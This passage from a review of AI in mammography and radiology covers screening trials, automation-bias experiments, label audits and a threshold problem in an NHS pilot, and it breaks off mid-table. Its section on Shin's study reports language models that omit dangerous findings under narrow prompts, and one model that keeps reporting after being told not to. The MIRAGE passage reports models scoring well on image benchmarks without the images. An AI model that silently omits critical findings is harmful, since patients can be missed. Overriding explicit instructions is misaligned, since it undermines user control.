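PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, was much larger than MASAI but was not randomized. Its software, made by the company Vara, adds two features to ordinary double reading. It tags the examinations it scores as least suspicious, 57% of the total, as "normal". For the 1.5% it scores as most suspicious, it provides what the company calls a safety net. The radiologist first reads the examination without help. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert.

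In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed the safety-net alerts in the AI group, the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used the software. The software scored 3,959 examinations above the safety-net threshold and showed the alert in 2,233. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 cases, recalled 541 of the women and diagnosed 204 cancers. About one displayed alert in eleven ended in a cancer diagnosis, which was often enough for radiologists to keep taking the alerts seriously.

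Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly overstated, because each woman had another reader who might have referred some of them anyway. The cases are still the most direct field evidence of software catching human misses, because the radiologists had looked at a mammogram, judged it normal, and changed their minds when the software marked a spot.

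The "normal" tag carries the opposite risk, since it may encourage radiologists to relax. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those with neither a tag nor a safety net. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group. In the control group, where the software also scored the mammograms but neither radiologist used it to file the report, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software classed as normal.

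Those figures are equivalent to 0.13 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 0.23 without. The difference is barely larger than chance would produce, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, so this is only a hint of complacency. Even if complacency explains the whole difference, the tag led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 that the safety net helped them find. Neither figure includes cancers that the software and both readers missed, because the study had not yet counted interval cancers.

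Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They also estimate that radiologists recalled slightly fewer women with the software, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Both results depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it, and the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 compared with 38.4.

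The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists unexpectedly read the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest. The new viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and colleagues who used a different viewer could not easily see notes made in it. The switching put a disproportionate share of the cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Other statistical methods gave similar results, and an analysis of a sham intervention found no effect, as expected. The correction looks sound, but more than half of the estimated benefit depends on it.

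Overdiagnosis is also a bigger worry here than in MASAI. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. In MASAI, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones.

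### Mammograms that nobody reads

In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists' readings of examinations tagged normal led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or 95 women recalled for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if radiologists had skipped these examinations, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that in AITIC, a Spanish trial, software labelled 19,917 of 31,301 examinations normal and no human looked at them. Two radiologists read each of the other 11,384 with AI support. The trial's abstract, on cancer.fr, reports that workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the AI workflow failed the non-inferiority test on that measure.

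The Spanish results bear on whether radiologists who see only the harder images judge them better or worse, which theory does not settle. About one in 50 of the examinations these radiologists read showed a cancer, compared with one in 140 if they had read them all. They found more cancers and recalled more women, as Evans and colleagues' work on rarity would predict, but the software's marks could have had the same effect. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, neither the detection rate nor the recall rate changed much.

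Some programmes have adopted AI without running their own trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after AI was introduced in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women, and reading fell by a third. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises caution with before-and-after figures like these. Many Swedish regions have also begun to use AI, and Lund University quotes MASAI's leader, Kristina Lång, calling the bar to getting started "rather low".

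### When reviewers overrule the AI

Some British centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, and others review every proposed recall. If software replaces the second reader, the arbitrators decide what happens to its findings.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this with old mammograms from 50,000 women, 45,602 after exclusions, at two London centres, one of each type. In the human arm, they used both readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of Google software. Some of the paper's authors were Google staff. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. They could see any earlier mammograms and the software's marks.

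The researchers knew which women had developed cancer over the 39 months after the mammogram, so they could check whether the software had flagged cancers that nobody found at the time. The counts below follow from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report.

| When doctors found the cancer | Women | Reader and AI, before arbitration | Reader and AI, after | Two readers, before arbitration | Two readers, after |
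|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 352 | 349 | 325 | 352 | 326 |
| Between screenings (interval cancer) | 136 | 44 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 80 | 19 | 30 | 13 |
| Total | 723 | 473 | 356 | 403 | 347 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm detected 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The AI arm's lead over two human readers fell from 70 cancers to nine, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

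Arbitrators also removed many false alarms, as the programme employs them to do. The software had recalled 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and arbitrators overruled 2,307 of those recalls. They also overruled 93 recalls of women who did have cancer, or about one for every 25 false alarms they removed. Whether that trade-off was acceptable depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Under the Swiss threshold described earlier, one missed cancer was in effect as bad as 158 false alarms, and by that standard the arbitrators overruled far too many recalls. But English screening recalls only about three women without cancer for each woman with it, and a service that accepted 25 would need many more clinics.

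The figure of 93 also overstates how many cancers the software located and the arbitrators then dismissed. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of these women. In 36 of the 84, the software had not located the cancer and had flagged the woman for recall because of something else on her mammogram. An arbitrator who dismisses a mark on healthy tissue has judged that mark correctly.

Coincidence probably explains many of these cases. The software marked something on 7% of mammograms from women without cancer. At the same rate, it would have recalled about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers by chance. On its own, it recalled 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round ones. When Warren and colleagues counted only marks in the right place, those shares fell to 16% and 15%. Scoring software only on whether it recalled the right women therefore greatly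 overstates how well it detects cancer early.

In the other 48 cases, the software had correctly marked at least one cancer, but the arbitrators still decided not to recall the woman. In 20 of these it had also marked harmless areas, and in four it had found one cancer but missed another. In the remaining 24, all of its marks were correct.

Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons for what Parasuraman and Riley would call disuse of the software. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Arbitrators may have seen no change since the last screening, or discounted the software because they knew it did not use earlier images. The software also gave no score or explanation with its marks. And 93% of all the cases they reviewed were harmless, so arbitrators had good reason to expect any given one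 was too.

Readers also seem to be more critical of software than of one another. In the French laboratory study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found that second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from software rather than another reader. They also dismissed 13 correct marks.

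Yet human review loses cancers even without AI. In the human arm, arbitration cut the number of interval cancers flagged from 21 to eight. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found that in 26.1% of interval cancers in a Swiss programme, radiologists had noticed something at the previous screening and discussed it in conference. In 13.5%, they had investigated further without finding cancer. So some of the women in London would probably have been wrongly cleared even if the arbitrators had agreed with the software.

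In a prospective study in Aberdeen, AI prompted staff to find cancers that routine reading had missed. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran AI alongside routine double reading of mammograms from 10,889 women. Staff reviewed the 1,345 cases in which the AI suggested a recall and the readers had decided against one. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less. Staff recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, four of which arbitrators had considered and dismissed before they saw the AI's opinion. Nobody yet knows how many of the other 1,290 women had cancer, because the three-year follow-up is not complete.

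Replacing a reader with AI also changes how people spend their time. In the London study, screen readings fell by 46%, allowing for examinations the software could not process. Arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time still fell by about 40%. But people spent a larger share of the remaining time deciding whether the software was wrong, which is the job Bainbridge thought people could not do.

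The arbitrators worked in somewhat artificial conditions, since their decisions affected no patients and only one of the 22 had used AI before. Fifteen of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. With experience they might trust it more and help some of those 24 women, or they might approve more of its false alarms.

### One piece of software, many results

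In MASAI, the AI group differed from the control group in the marks on the images, the number of readers and which cases got a second reader. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of these changes. Using AI only to mark images, or only to decide which cases get a second reader, might do better or worse.

In the Aberdeen study, De Vries and colleagues calculated how the results of using the same software would have differed across 17 workflows. As an extra check after double reading, the software raised detection by 10.4%, recalls by 11.3% and workload by 6%. When it replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, at its strictest threshold, workload fell by 44% but one cancer that routine screening had found was missed. Replacing the second reader only when both the software and the first reader saw nothing suspicious, at a more sensitive setting, cut workload by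 37% and recalls by 12.2%, and missed none of those cancers. The manager who chooses the workflow therefore affects patients as much as the engineers who built the software. However, most of the workflows were simulations, which assumed that people would read just as carefully whatever the software's role.

The same study documents a small latent error. An old fault in the hospital's computer system ended staff sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI. No one came to harm, because two people still read every mammogram. In a service that had given up its second readers, the same fault would have left staff with thousands of unexpected readings. Software settings can also need attention, and a live NHS pilot had to recalibrate its threshold.

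MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, as ecancer notes. The German and British studies suggest that AI can improve detection outside Sweden too, but they used different software and workflows and did not randomise women. A programme with less experienced readers could gain more from AI because those readers miss more cancers, or gain less because they are worse at spotting the software's mistakes.

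None of these studies shows whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer, which is the purpose of screening. Detection rates and interval cancer rates are reasonable substitutes, but a programme can raise its detection rate just by finding more harmless tumours.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in late 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* describes one group that gets standard screening and two that get screening with AI, and at least one person looks at every image. British women wait three years between screenings, so more interval cancers appear per woman than in Sweden. EDITH therefore has a better chance than MASAI of showing whether AI reduces them. Recruitment will take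 three years, so complete counts of interval cancers are unlikely before late 2032.

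## Reader experiments in which the AI is wrong

Laboratory experiments can separate the cancers that AI helps people find from those it leads them to miss, whereas a screening trial measures only the net effect. In these experiments, people judge images whose correct answers the researchers know, both with and without AI advice, and some of the advice is wrong. Usually the same people judge every image both ways, some weeks apart so that they forget what they saw. If someone finds a cancer alone but misses it when the AI flags nothing, the miss is probably an omission error, and if they recall a patient only after a false flag, the recall is probably a commission error.

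Some researchers use real software and choose images that it got wrong. Others make up the AI's advice, which gives them full control over the errors, but the errors may then fall on images that no real system would get wrong.

### The Nottingham study

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a University of Nottingham study, used real AI errors. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit, which marked every area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely flagged areas on 14 of the 20 mammograms from women without cancer.

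On the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the software. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the software. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that unaided readers had "32 percent higher" sensitivity, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes unaided sensitivity 82% higher.

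On the missed cancers, readers also fixed their gaze less often with the software, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it, or about one fixation fewer in a 30-second reading. An average over the whole image could hide a larger change around the tumour, but this difference hardly seems enough to explain why readers using the software missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without it. Perhaps they often saw the suspicious area and took the absence of a flag as evidence that it was harmless. That would be an error of interpretation, and telling readers to search more thoroughly would do little to prevent it.

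Surprisingly, the software's false flags led readers to recall fewer healthy women. On the 14 healthy women's mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% without the flags to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they read alone, but only two did after the software put three marks on it, two with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. A score of 35 out of 100 may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried about the same spot.

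Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should set thresholds to avoid misses, since readers can dismiss incorrect flags. But they warn against adding flags, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no flags to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold would add flags, so a vendor can follow both recommendations only by building more accurate software.

The study's main weakness is that everyone read alone first and with the software second. The second time, readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the software had missed and fewer of the healthy women it had flagged. The software may have caused this, but the same pattern would have appeared if readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone. A group that read twice without AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

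Other experiments make reluctance alone an unlikely explanation. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues in which different people read with and without the software, so reading order could not affect the results. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of those using it called the case a cancer, compared with 46% of those reading alone.

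In Bernstein and colleagues' own experiment, radiologists decided whether 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up scan. They worked unaided in the first session and saw made-up AI results in later ones, which were wrong on 12 of the X-rays. Where the fake AI missed a lung cancer, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% to between 21% and 33%, depending on how the researchers presented the results. Where it raised a false alarm, their false alarm rate rose from 51% to between 80% and 86%. A general reluctance to act could not have caused both increases, even though the unaided session came first. The sizes of the increases are very rough, because they come from five radiologists and only four missed cancers.

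It is unclear why false flags misled these radiologists and not the Nottingham readers. Lunit's scores indicated uncertainty, but the fake AI only labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter read the label aloud. A false flag also gives the reader a particular place to check, which a missing flag does not.

Even so, people sometimes catch what software misses. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* concerns children with a disease that makes bones brittle. A majority of the radiologists contradicted the AI 86 times and were right 76 times, and in 52 of those cases the AI had missed a fracture. This tally leaves out the cases in which most of the radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong.

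### Experience

The best-known experiment on experience is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in the breast. They believed that an AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

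| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are larger than the one in Nottingham, but they compare right advice with wrong advice, while the Nottingham figures compare wrong advice with none. Part of each fall therefore reflects the benefit of right advice. With right advice, the beginners scored almost as well as the experts, presumably because many of them copied it. Also, choosing the wrong category does not always mean missing a cancer.

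Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. A newer experiment by Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan found a smaller difference between experience levels. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers shifted 30% of a real system's ratings by one category without telling the readers. When readers saw the altered rating before forming their own view, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had only two readers, and the rates represent 25 and 18 of 60 cases, so one unusually trusting reader could account for the gap.

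In a Munich study, experience seemed to fully protect radiologists against false flags. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*). Half of the scans had at least one false flag. In each session the radiologists read one set of scans with AI and the other without, and they swapped the sets at least four weeks later. This design avoids the Nottingham study's problem with order.

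Three beginners rated the falsely flagged arteries as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. They recommended nine follow-up MRI scans for these findings without AI and 21 with it. The three most experienced radiologists rated the arteries as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

The same beginners also benefited most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the fall could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues included no scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm, which inflates the sensitivity figure and means the experiment could not test the situation that caused the trouble in Nottingham. Several readers said they trusted that the vendor had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about its misses.

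Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, seem to contradict these findings. They analysed 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, a far larger group than in any of the other experiments. Years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from assistance, but the size of the AI's error did affect the result.

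These findings may not contradict each other. Yu and colleagues measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice. If beginners gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, as they seem to have done in Munich, their net gain could be about the same as an expert's. Beginners sometimes gain more overall. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that in Singapore, AI raised the sensitivity of senior trainees by 8.7 percentage points and that of consultants by 2, though the consultants' gain could be due to chance.

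Yu and colleagues also found that weak readers can appear to gain most from AI because of how skill and benefit are measured. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of images will usually do better on the same images next time, with or without AI. Weak readers appeared to gain much more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same images, but with separate images, the link between skill and benefit was too weak to distinguish from chance.

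### Time pressure

Hospitals often buy software because their staff are short of time, so it matters whether people rely on it more when they are hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first without AI and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates. For half of the images, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

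AI advice made the estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the advice did slightly more harm than good near the 25% threshold, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. Rosbach and colleagues found that in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, people started on the correct side of the threshold and followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, they moved from the wrong side to the correct one.

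The study's headline figure, a 7% rate of automation bias, comes from the 38 harmful switches in 560 estimates. It can't fairly be compared with the less reassuring Nottingham result, because the 560 estimates include all those for which the AI was right. Some of the 38 switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers.

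Under the countdown, average reliance on the advice rose modestly, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors averaged 28 points with the countdown and 19 without, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from a backlog of cases and lasts all day.

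More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The difference between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18 on the same scale. Relying on the AI less would protect experienced pathologists from bad advice, but they would also benefit less from good advice.

### Why screening can still improve

The Nottingham result and the higher sensitivity in the Swedish trial can both be true, as the break-even formula shows. If the AI flags 90% of cancers and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the rest, then out of 1,000 cancers, readers find 32 fewer among the 100 that the AI misses. To make up for this, they must find 32 more among the 900 it flags, a gain of about 3.6 percentage points.

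In the Nottingham test, the software flagged only 26 of the 40 cancers, or 65%. With the same loss, readers would have needed a gain of about 17 points on the flagged cancers to break even. Readers who behaved the same way could therefore find fewer cancers in a test like this one and more in a clinic.

A system that suits its clinic can realistically flag 90% of cancers. The software in the Swiss programme did so on Siemens images, but at the same threshold it flagged only about two-thirds of cancers on Philips images, much as in the Nottingham test. If radiologists had relied on it for the Philips images as the Nottingham readers did, the unsuitable threshold would have led them to miss cancers they could have found alone. Anyone who reviewed those mammograms later would see the tumours and might well blame the radiologists.

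Radiologists can look at less of an image and still read it more accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women, half of them with cancer. The researchers did not select cases to include many AI errors. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that with AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they looked at the lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and their specificity from 89% to 91.1%. Either increase could be due to chance, but a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity across all thresholds clearly improved. The radiologists did better because the software usually directed them to the right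 part of the image.

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and when it missed an abnormality, readers went along with it 70% of the time. Yet with the AI's help, their overall score rose from 68.9% to 90.0% on a combined measure where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The readers had done so poorly alone that the benefit of correct advice in most cases far outweighed the harm from following the AI when it was wrong.

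Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts the Nottingham study with one published in the same journal a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the level of breast specialists. Figures in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) imply that the general radiologists' detection rose from about 3.1 to 4.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Pesapane argues that the human reader, not the algorithm, explains the difference between the two studies. Readers surely matter, but the choice of cases could explain much of the difference. The Nottingham researchers deliberately filled their test with software failures and reported the results on those cases separately.

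The harm from a missed flag also depends on when readers see the AI's output. The German safety net shows its alert only after a radiologist has judged the mammogram normal, so a missing alert cannot mislead the radiologist during that first reading. When AI replaces the second reader, the first reader may never see its marks. The Nottingham result applies most directly to software that shows its marks from the start. If two readers both see those marks, a missing flag may mislead both, and the second reading protects the patient less than it used to.

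### From the laboratory to the clinic

None of these experiments can show how often automation bias harms patients, because in most of them the researchers set the AI's error rate. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the Milan researchers say their results show the direction of the bias and are not an estimate of how often it occurs in screening.

The loss may also be smaller in a clinic. The Nottingham readers found 71% of the unflagged cancers when they read alone, which left room for a large drop, but they also recalled women very freely. Their specificity of 21% means that they recalled 79% of the healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly flagged. These were difficult cases, but English readers normally want to recall fewer than 5% of the women they screen. With a stricter standard, the Nottingham readers would probably have found fewer of the 14 cancers alone, so the software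 could not have made them miss as many.

On the other hand, complacency could make the loss larger. The Nottingham readers had little experience of AI, and their system was wrong on almost half of the cases. Readers can quickly lose trust in such a system. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students advice from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Each participant saw just three examinations, yet their reported trust fell by the end. Radiologists who rarely see their software fail might therefore lose more than 32 points on the cancers it misses. An experiment that followed the same readers for months could test this, but it would need very many images to include enough rare failures.

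Real consequences could also change how people respond to false flags. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged aneurysm even if they did not believe it was real, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. In the laboratory, they could dismiss the flag without that risk.

Yet in at least one screening programme, doctors trusted AI too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women, radiologists met to discuss every mammogram that a reader or the AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. They therefore found about ten cancers per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, compared with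 five per 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist, even though they recalled the AI-flagged women about a third as often.

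## Audits of errors in training data, model design and settings

Outside the laboratory, an AI system's mistakes come from choices people made when they selected and labelled the training images, trained the system, decided what it should report, set its threshold and updated it. Auditors have found problems at each of these steps.

### Labels and samples

Developers need a correct answer, or label, for every training image. Radiologists' time is expensive, so the builders of large public X-ray collections usually had a program extract the labels from radiologists' original reports. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, checked the labels for enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection from Boston. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 chest X-rays and found an enlarged heart in 1,080, of which the collection's labels had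 identified 14.

The program had mostly read the reports correctly. Radiologists had explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart in only 55 of the 1,066 missed cases. The other reports did not mention one, and 979 of those X-rays carried the label "No Finding". A doctor who orders an X-ray to look for pneumonia may not need to hear about a long-standing enlarged heart, so the radiologist who left it out may have done nothing wrong. The error arose later, when someone treated a report written for one purpose as a complete list of what the image showed.

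Enlarged hearts are an extreme case; the labels identified about a fifth of the cases of fluid around the lungs. The audit also covered only selected inpatients at one hospital, and the reviewers may have called hearts enlarged more readily than the original radiologists did. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues did not compare a model trained on the faulty labels with one trained on corrected labels, so the harm to patients is unknown. But *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models readily learn to repeat errors in their training labels. If the test labels come from the same source, a model that fails to detect enlarged hearts will still score well.

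A correctly labelled dataset can still have too few images of some kinds. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a mammography dataset in which 71.3% of the studies came from Hologic machines and 7.3% from GE. One software version on one Hologic model accounted for 45.8%. Developers who trained a system on this dataset would risk the same trouble the Swiss programme had with its Philips images.

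Some patients differ from those in the usual test sets. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, each read by one radiologist with commercial software. About one woman in five had had breast surgery or carried a small marker clip from an earlier biopsy. Among women without cancer, the software put 5.9% of those with surgery and 6.2% of those with clips in its highest risk category, compared with 2.7% of those with neither. The higher rates meant about 170 extra false alarms among the 5,100 women with surgery or clips. In some cases the software had marked the clip itself. In all three groups, it gave about nine in ten cancers at least an intermediate score.

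The vendor's guide gave an expected rate of 167 cancers per 1,000 women in the highest category. The actual figure was 136 for women with neither history and about 49 for the others, so a radiologist who trusted the guide would have overestimated the second group's risk more than threefold. Ambinder and colleagues suggest that developers include more women from the second group in the training data. They did not have the original training data, so they cannot show that a poor sample caused the false alarms. The cause may instead be that scars can look like cancer, which is a problem for radiologists too.

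### Shortcuts

A system can also learn to recognise something that merely accompanies a disease. The standard example, now several years old, concerns collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) recount how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a system on X-rays with and without drains. Its AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. AUC is the chance that a system scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The patients without drains include those not yet treated, who need the diagnosis most.

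Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model that learns from images and text. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The model's confidence also rose in its later layers, as it does in models known to use a local cue like a drain, but this is weak evidence of a shortcut because it rose for collapsed lungs without drains too. Label errors made the audit harder. The researchers checked five images labelled as having no drain, and three showed a drain. Another public collection included a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

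Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, tested this more directly by using an image generator to add one disease to each normal chest X-ray and checking whether a model's scores for other diseases changed. The scores changed in all four models. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised one model's scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these increases may have been justified, because the generator often also enlarged the heart, which the researchers had not requested, but an enlarged heart would hardly explain a higher score for a hernia.

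The researchers then trained a model on both real and edited images. This largely removed the shortcuts and improved accuracy for five of six diseases on images from other hospitals. It also introduced a milder, opposite fault. The new model tended to underrate a disease when another was present, because each edited image had only one added disease.

Good test scores do not rule out shortcuts. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading AI models on questions about images without showing them the images. On every benchmark, seeing the images added less accuracy than the models had already achieved without them. On a chest radiology benchmark, a small text-only model trained on questions and answers alone beat both these models and human radiologists, so a hospital that relied on that benchmark could buy a system that cannot analyze images.

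### What the system reports

Designers also decide how many findings a system can mark. The software at Johns Hopkins could mark at most two on each view of the breast. Ambinder and colleagues suspect that scars and clips sometimes used up both marks and left none for a cancer. The software marked a smaller share of the cancers in these women, about 80% compared with 87%, but they had only 41 cancers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

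With general-purpose models, the person who writes the instructions makes this decision. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 scan descriptions, each including a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the dangerous one nearly every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the two OpenAI models mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% and 9% of cases, and the two Anthropic models did so in 48% and 53%.

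Three larger models differed even more on a subset of 24 descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule, although only nine of its answers were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 83%. Opus kept reporting it even when told not to and warned that doing so would count as a failure.

A model that reports only the nodule when instructed to is arguably working as intended. The request for a work-up is a fairer test, since a doctor who asked a colleague for one would expect to hear about a collapsed lung. People also overlook things they aren't looking for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla pasted into it. But one badly worded instruction can make a model omit other findings in every scan a hospital processes.

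Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model checked each narrow report against the original description for important omissions. It recovered all 24 dangerous findings that the first model had left out and raised three false alarms on 24 descriptions with no such finding. This was an easy test because the descriptions stated the findings in words. Shin found similar omissions with images, but the unexpected objects were stars and discs pasted onto X-rays. Newer models have since come out and may behave differently.

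### The threshold in the NHS pilot

The live NHS pilot is an unusually well-documented case of a wrong setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google's software ran alongside normal screening at 12 London sites of two screening services from late November 2023 to early February 2024. It processed mammograms from 9,266 women. Nobody used its output to decide the women's care, so its mistakes harmed no one.

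The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service using mammograms from 2016. In their earlier test, on mammograms taken mostly in 2015 and 2016 at five services, the software had recommended recall for 6.5% of women and the first human readers for 5.5%. In the pilot the gap was far wider:

| Share of women recommended for recall | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
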